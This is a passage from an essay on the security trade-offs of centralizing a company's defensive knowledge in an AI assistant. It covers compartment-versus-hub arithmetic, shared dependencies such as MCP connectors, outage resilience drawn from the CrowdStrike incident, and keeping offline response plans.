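Economists have studied the same choice in criminal organizations. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, ask who in such a group should know about whom. Members who share information about themselves can trust and discipline one another, so the group works better. But when the police catch someone, they also catch everyone that person knows about.

An example in the 2006 draft by Baccara and Bar-Isaac shows how the answer changes. A group has four members, A, B, C and D. It gains 1 when a member gives their details to another, and loses 2 when the police catch a member. A and B each have a 1/4 chance of being caught, and C and D each have a chance of β, which is at least 1/4. A and B pair up, and C must choose whether to confide in D or in that pair.

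Confiding in someone costs the group only when the police would have missed C otherwise, which has a probability of 1 − β. If C confides in D, the expected cost is

$$2(1-\beta)\,\beta$$

If C joins A and B, the police reach C by catching either of them, and the chance of that is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The expected cost is then

$$2(1-\beta)\,\tfrac{7}{16}$$

C should therefore join the pair only if β is above 7/16. Below that, two separate cells are better. Members who are about equally easy to catch should stay in cells, and a central hub makes sense only if its members are much safer than everyone else.

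The hub in this example has two members, which raises its risk from 25% to about 44%. A company that treats its assistant as a well-protected hub should likewise count everyone who can administer it, including the vendor's staff. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that their trade-off may apply to lawful firms that worry about rivals hiring well-informed staff. Their model fits an assistant only loosely, because the members in it share secrets to build trust, while a security team shares them to answer questions.

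*Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) supports centralizing more strongly. It models a designer who builds a network and places its defenses, and an attacker who then tries to spread through it. In many circumstances, the designer does best by connecting everything to one central point and spending the whole defense budget there, though several hubs do better under some conditions. The result therefore supports centralizing an organization's knowledge only if the organization also moves its security budget to the same place.

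### A worked example

In this illustration with made-up numbers, a company divides its defensive knowledge into ten compartments of equal value. If the compartments are stored separately, an intruder has a 5% chance each year of breaking into each compartment, independently of the others. If one central store holds everything, better protection lowers the yearly chance of a break-in to 2%.

Suppose first that harm adds up, so that losing one compartment costs 1 unit and losing all ten costs 10. The expected harm per year is:

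$$\text{compartments: } 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \qquad \text{central store: } 0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$$

The central store is less likely to have any breach at all. If a company splits its knowledge into ten compartments, each with an independent 5% chance of being breached in a given year, it loses at least one in about 40% of years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), though it will almost never lose all ten.

Harm may not add up so simply, because some defensive knowledge is dangerous mainly in combination. To represent this, suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of compartments lost, so that one costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. For the compartments, the company needs the average of N², where N is the number lost. This equals the variance of N plus the square of its average:

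$$E[N^2] = (10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95) + 0.5^2 = 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725$$

The central store's expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0, so the compartments now win easily.

This result assumes that the ten break-ins are independent. Add a 1% chance each year that an intruder steals one login that opens all ten, such as an administrator's. In the other 99% of cases, the earlier figure applies:

$$(0.01 \times 100) + (0.99 \times 0.725) = 1.0 + 0.718 \approx 1.72$$

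That one login accounts for more than half of the expected harm. If the chance of it being stolen were about 1.3%, the compartments would be no safer than the central store.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that builds the central store but keeps the ten originals. It has a 2% chance of losing everything, and otherwise it faces the original risk.

| Design | Expected harm if harm adds up | Expected harm if harm grows with the square |
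|---|---|---|
| Ten separate compartments | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Ten compartments, with a 1% chance that one login opens all | 0.60 | 1.72 |
| One central store, originals removed | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| One central store, originals left open | 0.69 | 2.71 |

The last row is the worst under both assumptions, and it is probably closest to what companies do when they add an assistant to their existing systems.

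Nobody seems to have measured any of these inputs for real organizations. Estimating the 5% and 2% would require comparable records of break-ins at both types of store, and public breach reports leave out too many cases. The 2% should also rise if a richer store attracts better attackers. If harm is proportional to the amount exposed, the central store remains safer until its risk reaches 5%, which leaves considerable room for that increase. If harm grows with the square of the amount exposed, the central store's risk would have to fall below 0.73% to beat independent compartments.

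The comparison depends most on how harm grows with the number of compartments lost, which is also the hardest input to measure. If harm grows as a power of that number, the two designs tie at a power of about 1.5, where losing twice as many compartments is 2.8 times as bad. A company can roughly judge the power by considering what an intruder could do with each compartment alone. If the answer is always "not much without the others," the power is closer to 2.

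### Shared points of failure

The chance that all compartments are breached together is easier for a company to investigate than the other inputs, because it can list every account, program and vendor that can reach more than one compartment. The list will usually include the sign-in system, the backup software and the few administrators who manage all the servers. LastPass had split a secret between two places, but one engineer's vault contained both parts.

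Assistants can add shared dependencies that are harder to see. Many now reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a single network accounts for 85.5% of the internet-based MCP servers it studied. Ten teams could each buy an assistant from a different vendor and still depend on that network for most of their connectors. An outage there would be more likely than a theft, but it would affect all ten teams at once.

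*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI components meant to be separate can all be compromised through a tool interface they share. If ten assistants for ten compartments all call the same program to search the logs, whoever controls that program can feed them all false results and record their queries. Companies that separate their indexes should therefore check whether they have separated the connectors too.

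### When nobody can reach the assistant

A team can still use a response plan that a thief has copied, but if the plan exists only in the assistant, nobody can use it while the assistant is down. An attack makes an outage more likely, since ransomware may lock the servers the assistant runs on or the sign-in system may stop working. The team may also have to switch the assistant off because an intruder might be reading it.

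The largest recent failure of security software came from a faulty update, not an attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Because many large organizations used Falcon, a flaw in one file disrupted them all on the same morning.

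CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit recovery key for that machine. The repair instructions were simple and public, but some organizations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too.

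An assistant can also weaken a team's ability to manage without it. Whenever the assistant went offline for maintenance, the university's three heaviest users asked when it would be back, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." All three had at least six months' experience and could have done the lookups by hand. An analyst who starts after the assistant arrives may never learn to do them by hand.

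Practitioners disagree about how much AI assistants threaten security teams' own skills. In ITPro's *AI security tools promise to supercharge productivity*, Jeff Watkins, a technology executive, warns that teams could lose the skill to deal with new threats on their own. Mike Isbitski, of the security company Sysdig, thinks the worry is overblown and compares assistants to calculators in classrooms. A team can find out how much it depends on its assistant by turning it off for one shift every few months and seeing which tickets stall.

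CISA's ransomware guide tells organizations to keep a hard copy and an offline version of their incident response plan. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises them to make sure they can access their playbooks, checklists and contact details when their computers are down.

An offline copy is another thing to steal, but a remote intruder can't search a binder in a locked cabinet. The binder needs only what the team would use in the first day or two of an incident, including phone numbers, the order in which to restore systems, and how to get the recovery keys. The keys themselves can go in a safe that takes two people to open. Paper goes out of date, so someone has to replace the pages when the plan changes. Wrong phone numbers are easiest to catch during a drill, when the team works from the binder and calls each one.
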